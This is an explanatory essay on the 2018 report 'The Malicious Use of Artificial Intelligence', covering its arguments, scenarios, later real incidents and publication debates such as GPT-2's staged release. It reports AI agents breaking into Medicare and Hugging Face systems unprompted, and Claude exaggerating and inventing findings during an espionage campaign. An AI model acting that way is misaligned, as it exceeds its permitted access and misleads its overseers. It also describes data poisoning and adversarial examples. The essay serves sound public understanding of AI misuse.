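# "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence": the February 2018 report, its recommendations and its reception

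## How the report was made and what it argues

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, is a 100-page report on how people might deliberately use artificial intelligence (AI) to harm others, and on what researchers and governments could do about it. Its 26 authors, from 14 institutions, published it in February 2018. As far as they knew, nobody had yet publicly documented an attack that used AI, so the report is mostly a forecast. The authors reasoned from general features of the technology to the kinds of attack those features would make cheaper or newly possible.

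Before the report, researchers in AI safety, who try to make AI systems reliably do what their designers and users intend, were studying accidents. Scholars of AI's social effects wrote mostly about unintended harms such as algorithmic bias. Deliberate harm had come up in a congressional hearing, at a White House workshop and in a Department of Homeland Security report, and specialists had examined single cases such as the subversion of autonomous weapons. Brundage and colleagues claimed that nobody had yet analysed AI and malicious intent comprehensively. This seems fair as a claim about breadth, though they pointed to a 2017 report by Allen and Chan that covered similar topics with more attention to US national security. Allen also co-wrote the 2018 report.

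### From a workshop to a report

Work on the report began at a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. According to the Cambridge centre's announcement, the organisers invited specialists in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement. Participants met under the Chatham House rule, which let them repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so outside readers cannot trace ideas in the report to the people who raised them.

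The first day opened with briefings on cybersecurity, AI and robotics. In the afternoon, small groups discussed threats and scenarios, and then possible defences. A smaller group came back on the second day, agreed that the field needed a research agenda, and voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable. The vote guided the later writing, and the plan for an agenda led to about twenty pages of open questions for other researchers in the finished report. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft and sent it to every attendee and to further experts. Three of the co-authors announced the report in OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), where they described almost a year of sustained work. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, paid for part of that work.

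The report lists its authors in order of contribution. Jack Clark of OpenAI, then a non-profit AI research company, is third, followed by Helen Toner of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Allan Dafoe, who worked on the international politics of AI at Oxford and Yale, is seventh, and Dario Amodei of OpenAI is last. Other authors came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank.

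Only 16 of the 36 workshop participants listed in an appendix are among the report's 26 authors. The other ten authors, including the two from the security company Endgame, do not appear on the list. Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge was one of the 20 participants who did not become authors. The authors warned that participants did not necessarily endorse every finding, and they admitted to "many disagreements" among themselves.

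### What counted as malicious use

The authors defined malicious use loosely, as any practice "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". In practice they considered two kinds of attacker, those who use AI against someone and those who compromise an AI system that someone else runs. The attacker may be a government, so the definition includes state surveillance that suppresses dissent.

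The report also covers only technologies that already existed, at least as early research demonstrations, or were plausible within five years, meaning by early 2023. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, took this short horizon to convey urgency. In the University of Cambridge's publicity piece, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, the co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke more loosely of "the next five to ten years". The five-year limit is the right one for scoring the report's forecasts.

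The report left out indirect harms such as mass unemployment, and dangers that arise between parties who mean no harm, such as AI developers cutting corners on safety to stay ahead of one another, or conflicts escalating because autonomous weapons act too fast. It called these threats real, important and urgent. It also left out the concentration of power in a few organisations, which some people at the workshop thought was the biggest threat from AI.

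Dafoe returned to the omission a year later. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse draws attention to the last person or machine in a chain of causes. In their example, a fatal crash in 2018, an Uber self-driving car detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an over-sensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars. The same kind of pressure presumably affects how much a company spends on preventing misuse. The report's narrow scope kept it to a manageable size but left out this cause of misuse.

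### Six properties and three changes

The argument centers on six properties of AI that matter for security. The first, on which the others depend, is that AI is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Brundage and colleagues say AI is dual-use in the same way human intelligence is, since some tasks that require intelligence are harmless and others are not. A program that searches software for security holes helps both the owner who wants to close them and the criminal who wants to get in. A drone that can deliver a parcel may need few changes to deliver a bomb. Researchers may therefore be unable to avoid the problem simply by declining to build harmful systems.

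AI systems are also commonly efficient and scalable, and the authors gave both words exact senses. An efficient system, once trained and running, does a task faster or more cheaply than a person would. A scalable one can do the task many more times if its owner adds computing power or makes copies. Face recognition has both qualities: once somebody has built it, covering another camera costs far less than hiring another analyst. (Training is another matter. The authors noted that people still learned most tasks from far less data than machines did.)

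AI also has the potential to exceed human ability. It had already done so at chess and Go, and the authors saw no reason in principle why it couldn't outperform the best humans at many other tasks. AI can increase anonymity and psychological distance, since someone who kills with an autonomous weapon instead of a handgun need not be at the scene or look at the victim. It also spreads quickly. Powerful computers and drones cost money, but researchers often published their code with their papers, and others reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks.

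The remaining property is that AI systems have unsolved vulnerabilities, which differ from the bugs in ordinary software. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a system learns from so that the system later makes mistakes. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that the system misreads it, though a person would not. For instance, changing a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign might lead a self-driving car's software to take it for something else. The authors also included flaws in the goals that designers give to autonomous systems.

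The authors derived three changes from these properties, all assuming that nobody develops adequate defences. The first was that existing threats would expand. Cheap, copyable software that spreads quickly lets more people carry out a given attack, lets practised attackers carry it out more often, and makes it worthwhile to target victims they used to ignore. Anonymity and distance might also make people more willing to attack, but the evidence for this is thin. The authors cited the post-traumatic stress of military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets. That suggests killing from afar is still hard on the person who does it, but doesn't show that an easier method would lead to more killing. The authors also acknowledged that AI was only one of several causes, since cheap hobby drones had already let the Islamic State attack from the air.

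New threats would appear for two reasons. First, attackers could use AI to do things that no person can do, such as choosing the flight path of every drone in a large swarm, or that few people can do, such as imitating someone else's voice. Second, AI systems have their own vulnerabilities, so a defender who installs one gives attackers a new target. If many robots run identical software, a single attack could make them all fail together.

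The authors also expected the typical character of attacks to change. More attacks would be highly effective because of AI's efficiency, scale and superhuman performance. Targeting would be finer because software can sift through many potential victims. Anonymity would make attackers harder to trace. Attacks on AI systems themselves would become common because there would be more such systems to attack.

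Most of these steps are short, and they are logically valid, but they show only the direction of each of the three changes. The authors did not quantify the changes, and the size of each depends on costs that can't be inferred from the properties alone.

### Phishing as a worked example

The report's main example was phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that looks trustworthy in order to get money or information. Ordinary phishing sends everyone the same text, while spear phishing uses information about one person to tailor the message to them. Spear phishing works better, but it takes skilled labour to pick a valuable target, study the target's contacts and write a message that fits. Attackers have therefore had to choose between sending many weak messages and a few strong ones.

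Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hand-written spear-phishing message costs $50 and succeeds 10% of the time. The attacker then spends an average of $500 for each success, so the attack is profitable only against victims worth more than that. In general, this threshold is the cost of a message divided by its success rate. If software writes an equally effective message for 5 cents, the threshold falls to 50 cents.

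In a hypothetical population of one million people, a successful fraud would yield 1,000 dollars from each of 10,000 people and 20 dollars from each of the other 990,000. Working by hand, the attacker writes only to the 10,000 and defrauds 1,000 of them, because a message to anyone else would cost 50 dollars and bring in 2 on average. With the software, the attacker writes to all one million and defrauds 100,000. The attack reaches a hundred times as many people at the same success rate, so the trade-off between scale and effectiveness disappears. About two thirds of the takings now come from people the attacker would not have written to by hand.

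*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010), an older paper in the report's reference list, addresses why those people had been safe. Herley reasoned that an attacker who spends effort on each victim needs victims of above-average value, and that these are rare. By Herley's figure, fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth. Most users therefore never face most attacks, even if they neglect basic precautions. Software that does the work on each victim would end this accidental protection.

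The example assumes that defenders do not adapt. A million tailored messages give spam filters far more to learn from than ten thousand do, and people who get such messages every week may stop believing them. But these effects alone would restore the old threshold of 500 dollars only if they cut the success rate from 10% to 0.01%. The example also leaves out what happens after a victim falls for the message. If it costs the attacker 20 dollars to move each victim's money safely, the threshold is 20 dollars and 50 cents, and the 990,000 are again unprofitable to attack, however cheap the messages are to write. The authors expected criminals to automate parts of that work too, including payment processing.

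### Attackers against defenders

Brundage and colleagues analysed the attack-defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more once both sides use it, but did not claim to resolve the question. They looked at a period beginning about five years ahead, when both sides would use AI widely but would still need people.

The threat depended heavily on what attackers could obtain. The authors expected attackers' ability to do harm to grow significantly within five years if researchers kept publishing as openly as they did in 2018. They also expected developers and regulators to restrict access increasingly as the dangers became clear. They doubted that controls on code alone would fully succeed, because some people would not comply and well-resourced attackers could steal what they wanted. They thought a combination of measures would probably help against less capable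 attackers.

Defenders can also use AI at scale, as spam filters and malware detection already showed. The report also suggested that police might use AI to catch plots early for less money than guarding every possible target against drones, though better policing would not stop governments from abusing AI themselves. The security expert Bruce Schneier was more hopeful about the internet. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (2018), a Schneier on Security essay from the following month, he argued that defence lagged because it relied on slow human analysts against attacks that ran at computer speed. He expected AI to take over the analysts' work and help defence more than attack.

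Garfinkel and Dafoe, two of the report's co-authors, later suggested that both sides could be right at different times. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), they argued that when attackers and defenders both get better at finding software flaws, attackers benefit first and defenders later. As a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds the same share of them. If each finds 10%, attackers know of about 9 flaws that defenders have missed. That number rises to 25 when each finds 50%, falls back to 9 at 90%, and reaches zero when both sides find everything.

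A more recent model also favours defenders, if they can layer their defences. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models an intruder who must get past *n* defences, each of which fails with probability *p*. The chance that at least one of *N* independent attacks gets through is 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ. With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attacks carry a risk of about one in a thousand. By the same formula, 25 such defences keep the risk below that level against a million attacks. But real defences cost money and interfere with work, and if attackers learn from their failures, defenders also have to detect them in time. Whether AI favours attackers or defenders overall remains an open question. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four possible effects, some favouring attackers and some defenders.

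A household cannot afford the 25 layers of defence that a bank can, so Brundage and colleagues expected governments and large corporations to protect themselves first. That would make the largest attacks, such as one on a facility that holds weapons of mass destruction, the least likely. Small firms, poor states, old-fashioned companies and private individuals would have to wait until someone built protection into the products they already used, or offered it cheaply. Large technology companies could do that, though this would give them more power and data, and so could non-profits such as Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The market might not provide this protection. The victims of a data breach usually have no say over the security of the company that lost their data, so Brundage and colleagues thought that regulation might have to correct the incentives.

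"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" argues that people will be much harder to protect from manipulation than computers from intrusion. It briefly gives two reasons, that even cybersecurity experts fall for well-aimed spear phishing and that AI will get better at social interaction. Defences tend to prevail, it argues, where the solution is visible, needs little new coordination and suits existing incentives. Many software flaws fit that description because a company that finds one can send a fix to its customers' machines, but there is no such fix for misplaced trust. Schneier's argument doesn't apply to manipulation either, because AI may replace the analyst who watches the network but not the person who reads the email. Nor does Garfinkel and Dafoe's, if defenders gain their later advantage only because the supply of flaws eventually runs out. The report predicts that governments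 will weaponise whichever kinds of attack prove hardest to stop. It also warns that if attackers remain hard to identify and punish, a steady run of small and medium-sized attacks could erode people's trust in one another and in their governments.

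## The digital, physical and political threats it described, and what has happened since

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" illustrated its argument with short scenarios and a few pieces of fiction, sorted into three domains. Digital attacks target computer systems, physical attacks target people and infrastructure, and political attacks target a society's ability to debate and govern itself. A few of the scenarios were already happening on a small scale, but Brundage and colleagues warned that they were not "definitive forecasts". Some might not be technically possible within five years, others might be possible but never happen, and people would certainly invent unforeseen uses. A scenario that never came true doesn't refute the report, but it is still useful to know which ones did, and when.

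### Digital attacks

In the first story, Jackie manages a building's security robot, which its manufacturer guarantees nobody can hack. While the robot updates, she sees a Facebook advertisement for a model train set on sale near her house. Jackie, who keeps a model train on her desk, requests the brochure, opens it, and then logs back in to the robot's controls. The brochure contains malware that steals her password, which will soon be sold. An AI system chose model trains as the lure based on her online profile, and a human freelancer built the rest of the attack.

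In another story, AI gets better at finding flaws in software. Large companies and some governments benefit first, but within a year or two criminals use the same methods to build ransomware called WannaLaugh. It infects hundreds of millions of devices, mostly old phones, laptops and household gadgets, and tens of millions of people have to pay 300 euros each to get their data back. The countermeasures that stop it ruin millions more devices. The report also lists smaller possibilities, such as software that haggles with ransom victims, ranks targets by wealth or floods a website with automated visitors that behave like people.

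In 2018 the evidence for these threats came from researchers who attacked systems in order to improve them. In a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, programs attacked one another without human help, but the winner did poorly against human experts. 62% of people surveyed at Black Hat, a security conference, expected attackers to use AI within twelve months. The authors knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but added that one might be hard to recognise, since a phishing email looks much the same whether a person or a program wrote it.

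The report's best example was an experiment at the security company ZeroFox. *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* (Seymour and Tully, 2016) described a program that picked promising targets on Twitter and sent each one a link in a tweet about a topic they often posted on. The researchers sent 90 of these tweets and estimated a success rate between 30% and 66%. Earlier studies had found rates of 5–14% for mass phishing and 45% for spear phishing by hand. Seymour and Tully explained in the slides for their talk that the range is wide because only 27 clicks, or 30%, certainly came from Twitter, and bots may have made some of the others. All 90 recipients had used the hashtag #cat, and there was no control group.

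The slides also describe a two-hour race in which a person copying and pasting messages reached about 200 people and got 49 clicks, while the program reached 819 and got 275. The program's advantage was mostly in volume, which fits the report's argument about efficiency and scale.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) made a better comparison of phishing emails written by people and by software in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people in and around universities, who expected marketing emails, and split them at random into four groups. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary scam email, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails by software alone, and 56% for emails by software with human help. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true gap between the experts and the software alone could be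 more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the software wrote a different one for each person.

In a much larger trial, people personalised phishing emails more effectively than software did. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. Generic messages got clicks from 3.9% of recipients, compared with 10.0% for messages personalised by software and 24.2% for those personalised by people. The researchers used only models that could run on their own computers and looked at only five search results per person, so a determined attacker could probably do better. The automated emails cost about 3 cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click. AI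 has eased the trade-off between scale and effectiveness, as the report expected, but on this evidence it hasn't removed it.

Criminals were slower to adopt AI than the Black Hat respondents expected. In the best-known early case, from March 2019, thieves used software to imitate a German executive's voice and persuaded the head of a British energy firm to transfer 220,000 euros, an insurer told The Wall Street Journal. The report had described this kind of impersonation and suggested that software might eventually pose as someone in a video call. That happened after the report's five-year horizon. In January 2024, the engineering firm Arup lost about 25 million dollars when an employee in Hong Kong joined a call with faked colleagues.

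Most documented cases are more recent still. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online catalogue, covers the period from January 2023, and its first case dates from that April. It lists 5 cases for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. These are published reports, so part of the growth may reflect growing interest in the subject. AI's role has also changed. In all 27 cases from 2024, it only assisted a human attacker, while in 79 of the 177 cases from 2026 it did some of the attack work itself.

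The turning point seems to have been 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's model, Claude, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic named no victims, and outsiders can't verify most of its account.

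A year later, attackers' AI needed less supervision. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that, from late September 2026, one hacker's AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and breached about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. The AI cost about 5,000 dollars, or 50 dollars per breach. This fits the 2018 report's prediction that attacks would become cheaper.

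Google reported in November 2026 what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. The targets were French media, entertainment and education websites (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). How this differs from the September attacks depends on what counts as a human role. Google also counted 22 flaws in August 2026 that attackers had exploited before the software's makers knew of them, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. It is unclear how many of these AI had found. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described one attacker with a tool for exploiting such a flaw. Google believed AI had helped to develop the tool. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google may have prevented that by finding it first. So criminals now have the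 methods from the WannaLaugh story, but there has been no outbreak on that scale.

### Physical attacks

The first physical scenario also involves a robot. A cleaning robot enters the underground car park of a ministry in Berlin at night, follows two of the ministry's own robots of the same model into a lift and parks beside them. For a while it sweeps corridors and collects litter. Then it recognises the finance minister, drives up to her and explodes, killing her and wounding members of her staff. The police trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, where someone bought it with cash, but have no further leads.

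In this scenario, the attacker buys an ordinary product, stays far from the scene and relies on the machine to recognise the victim. In other scenarios, self-aiming rifles let novices shoot like snipers, one person launches many armed drones, and swarms of robots coordinate their attacks faster than people could.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicted that attack would outpace defence in the near term, mainly because of cost. Americans registered more than 670,000 drones in 2016 and 2017, and anyone could download software for detecting faces, planning routes or coordinating several machines. Defences such as radar, lasers and nets are expensive and protect only the place where they stand, so an airport can afford them but a city can't put them on every street. The report identified two bottlenecks that might help defenders. One company, DJI, made about 70% of consumer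 drones, and many states already restricted the explosives an attacker would need.

Houthi attacks on shipping in the Red Sea later showed how much more it can cost to shoot down a drone than to buy one. In December 2023 Politico reported that the US Navy was firing missiles worth about 2 million dollars at drones worth about 2,000 dollars. The missiles mostly worked, so the defenders' problem was cost. But these drones didn't need AI, since a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without it.

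The attack closest to the cleaning-robot story came in August 2018, six months after the report, when two drones carrying explosives blew up near President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela as he spoke in Caracas. The explosions wounded seven soldiers but not Maduro. By all accounts, people piloted the drones. Attackers had used commercial drones as weapons before the report and had done so again by February 2023, but without the AI that made the report's scenarios new.

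Libya may be an exception. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that government-aligned forces had used drones, including the Turkish Kargu-2, to hunt retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that any of them had chosen a target on its own or killed anyone that way.

Clearer evidence comes from Ukraine, where radio jamming gives both armies a reason to let software steer drones over the last stretch to the target. A person still usually picks the target. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, wrote that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, an army needs one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. When Ukraine sent 117 drones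 against Russian air bases in June 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that each had its own operator, whereas the report had imagined one person launching many.

Armies have therefore carried out part of the physical scenarios, mostly after 2023. No well-documented attack by a terrorist or other small group has used a true swarm or a machine that found and killed a particular person. People do seem to be trying to build weapons with AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some involving conventional weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The technology may have spread slowly to small groups because a human pilot is cheap and good enough for most attacks, and explosives are still hard to get.

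### Political attacks

In the report's political scenario, a man named Avinash is angry about corruption and cyberattacks. He writes long rants online, orders materials for a protest sign and buys smoke bombs to let off after a speech in a park. The next day a police officer comes to his workplace because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him as a potential threat. Avinash calls this ridiculous, and the officer tells him he can't argue with 99.9% accuracy.

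He could have argued. Suppose that 100 people in a city of one million are plotting violence, and that the system is wrong about 0.1% of plotters and 0.1% of everyone else. It catches practically all of the 100. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 innocent people, which is about 1,000. The share of alarms that are right is then

99.9 / (99.9 + 999.9) ≈ 9%.

Half of the alarms would be right only if the error rate for innocent people were ten times lower, at 0.01%. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here, because a system that never flagged anyone would be wrong only about the 100 plotters and so would be 99.99% accurate. But a government that wants to frighten its critics may not mind the false alarms.

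Arrests like Avinash's had already happened on a large scale. The *China Cables*, leaked Chinese documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, show that a policing database flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and detained another 706. The report came out eight months later, when the documents were still secret. It argued that authoritarian states already collected data on most citizens but found it too expensive to use, and that AI would make using it cheaper. Of all the report's scenarios, this one has the strongest evidence from within the five years.

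In late 2017, while "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" was being written, Reddit users began posting "deepfakes", videos in which software had put one person's face on another's body, often in pornography. The posters labelled them as fake. Reddit and other sites cracked down, which the report said had probably slowed the technique's spread a little. The report judged that recording and authentication technology still had an edge over forgery, but it expected people to lose the habit of treating a video as proof. It also warned that guilty people could dismiss real recordings as fakes.

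The report warned of forged videos of leaders, and one appeared within the five years it covered. In March 2022 hackers put a fake video of Zelensky on a Ukrainian news site, in which he seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The fake was crude, and Zelensky quickly answered with a video of his own.

The other political scenarios concerned persuasion. Campaigners would send personalised falsehoods to voters in swing districts, use AI to find influential people to bribe or mislead, or spread so much noise that real information became hard to find. The evidence in 2018 was that bots had tried to sway opinion during the Syrian civil war and the 2016 US election, though the report said nobody knew how well they worked.

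So far the measured effects on elections are small. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London counted 27 AI-generated items that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024, and found no sign that they had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found that half of their examples weren't meant to deceive anyone. They argued that the makers of the other half could have produced similar material cheaply without AI. Neither count covers private messages, where a personalised campaign would mostly take place.

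Experiments give more reason for concern, though less about personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with chatbots. The chatbots changed people's minds, but tailoring the argument to the person added little compared with training or instructing the model to persuade, which also made its claims less accurate. In the phishing trials, by contrast, personal details mattered a great deal, possibly because a phishing email has to look as if it belongs in someone's inbox, while a political argument mostly needs plausible facts. The participants in the chatbot study had agreed to the conversation, which most voters would not do.

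Anthropic's account of 2026 includes influence operations, surveillance and weapons, so people are attempting what the 2018 report described. Nobody has yet shown that AI-made content decided an election.

### What the scenarios left out

None of the scenarios involves a biological weapon. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* discusses biology as a field with useful experience of handling dangerous research, but not as something AI might help an attacker with, although its definition of malicious use would have covered that. The five-year horizon probably explains part of this omission, since the AI of 2018 couldn't have guided anyone through laboratory work. By September 2026, AI companies were dealing with the danger in practice. According to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), Anthropic had stopped attempts to use its models for research that could have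 led to biological weapons.

Because the report focused on intent, it also omitted attacks that nobody directed. In 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems without anyone telling them to. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

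In July another OpenAI agent got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during security testing. Moyo (2026) reported in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* that it reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had to detect the intruder, shut it out and work out whose data it had reached, as it would have with a criminal.

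## What it recommended on dual-use research and publication, and how that was tried

Brundage and colleagues were more tentative about remedies than about threats. They made four general recommendations and added a long list of questions for other researchers. They said they wanted to draw attention to possible measures, and that highly specific proposals might not be viable.

The first recommendation was for policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and to avoid measures that hold back research unless the benefits justify it. The second was for AI researchers to take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, by letting possible misuse influence what they work on and by contacting the people affected when they foresee a harmful application. Both recommendations came from a worry that participants had raised at the Oxford workshop. Policymakers who don't understand the technology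 may write bad rules, while researchers may avoid the subject of misuse because they fear for their field's reputation and funding, or expect premature regulation. Each problem makes the other worse, because researchers' silence leaves policymakers uninformed and bad rules give researchers more reason to keep quiet.

The third recommendation was to identify best practices in fields with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security, and adopt them in AI where they apply. The fourth was to involve more kinds of people in the discussion, including civil society groups, ethicists, businesses and the general public. Few people would object to the recommendations, but they name no institution that should act and set no deadline, so it is hard to say whether anyone has followed them. The report's open questions are easier to test, because some describe arrangements that companies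 later tried.

Red teaming has been the most widely adopted of the security proposals. Large AI developers now routinely have experts attack their models before release, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Several companies also pay outsiders who privately report flaws, as the report had suggested. Secure hardware has made less progress. Nvidia sells chips that can shield a model from whoever runs the machine, but chips that limit how many copies of a model exist, an idea from the workshop, are not in general use. The United States tried monitoring computing resources in October 2023, when the government ordered developers to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union still considers how much computing went into a model when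 deciding which developers face stricter duties.

### Three ways to share less

The authors gave more space to publication. They asked whether AI researchers should delay or withhold some of their work for security reasons.

A figure in the appendix relates openness to the skill needed to reproduce a capability. A vague description of an achievement is at the closed end, since it helps only people who can work out the rest. Pseudocode, an outline of an algorithm that a programmer still has to turn into a working program, requires less skill. Source code, trained models and tutorials are at the open end and require the least. The report suggests that openness might have several dimensions. For example, source code mostly reduces the skill needed, while a trained model saves the cost of training.

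In a pre-publication risk assessment, researchers would ask what could happen if a capability became widely available, then decide how much to publish. Computer security researchers already did something like this when they published a demonstration of a flaw without a fully working attack. The authors gave voice-imitation software as an example from AI. Withholding the details would keep it from people who couldn't build it themselves, but the authors conceded that this would also slow research and obstruct legitimate uses. They also asked whether anyone could tell in advance which capabilities were likely to be abused.

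Under central access licensing, customers use a capability on the provider's computers without receiving the underlying system. The provider can forbid malicious use, take offenders to court and limit how fast anyone can use the capability. It can also charge enough to make mass attacks unprofitable, but this is difficult because honest customers would have to pay the same charge. In the earlier phishing example, an automated message costs 5 cents and brings in an average of 2 dollars from an ordinary victim, so the charge would have to reach 1.95 dollars per message to protect such people. The report acknowledged that central access shuts out well-meaning researchers as well as criminals, that it concentrates power in the provider, and that outsiders might extract the model by querying it.

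Restricted sharing would give hazardous capabilities only to vetted people or organisations, such as those with good security that accept inspections. A tool that finds software flaws could go to defenders but not to the public. The authors compared this to the centres through which companies exchange information about cyberattacks. They expected restricted sharing to capture only part of the benefit of open publication, which lets many more people look for problems. They left open how members would come to trust one another.

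Brundage and colleagues did not propose a rule for choosing among these arrangements. They stressed the benefits of openness and warned that concerns about misuse "should not be used as an excuse" for more secrecy than security requires, for instance when the real motive is commercial. They wanted anyone who restricted publication to explain why in public, so that others could judge the reasons.

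### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI ran the first prominent test in February 2019, when it introduced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and code for generating text with it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

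OpenAI feared people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, post abuse, and send spam and phishing messages. It called the decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. Brundage, Clark and Amodei signed the announcement, but its text does not name the report they had co-written. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gave a much fuller account of the release and did not cite the report either. Others connected the decision to the report at once. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) listed the report's four recommendations and noted that its lead author had been heavily involved in OpenAI's decision.

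According to Howard, most academic language researchers reacted badly, thinking that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of an existing model and that OpenAI was keeping it secret for publicity. Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, worried instead that a foreign government could easily afford to train one for a disinformation campaign, while many of the people who might build defences could not. He estimated that ten rented servers, each with eight graphics processors and costing about 5,300 dollars a month, could train GPT-2 in a month, and that trial and error could bring the total to as much as about 100,000 dollars. But he also valued the few months of warning the delay would give, and he remained undecided.

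OpenAI then released the model in stages, starting with a version that had 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May (355 million) and August (774 million), and the full model in November. Meanwhile, four universities and research centres studied the larger versions under legal agreements or through a secure connection, so OpenAI was also trying restricted sharing.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show they could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The delay lasted as long as it did partly because people like him, who could have ended it by publishing, decided not to.

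OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse but no evidence that any of them had carried it out, and those people seemed to have little technical skill. The researchers acknowledged that forums reveal little about governments and sophisticated criminals. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. Software for detecting synthetic text was right about 90–95% of the time, but OpenAI thought a practical system would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

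Perhaps nobody misused GPT-2 much because the delay worked, or because the model was too weak to be worth misusing. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but the second is more plausible. Solaiman and colleagues reported that it was still hard to get convincing messages from the model consistently without a lot of human supervision, and they found no significant move towards misuse even after the 774-million-parameter version was public.

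A staged release also fails if the model leaks. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers in 2022, but the trained model leaked 12 days later, according to Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Testers may also hesitate to publish unflattering results, because the developer chooses who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to make that choice, but developers still mostly choose their own testers.

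OpenAI turned to central access for its next model, GPT-3, which it offered as an online service from June 2020. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld even the model's size and training method, citing both competition and safety. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" had warned about this mixture of motives, and outsiders could not tell how much each one mattered.

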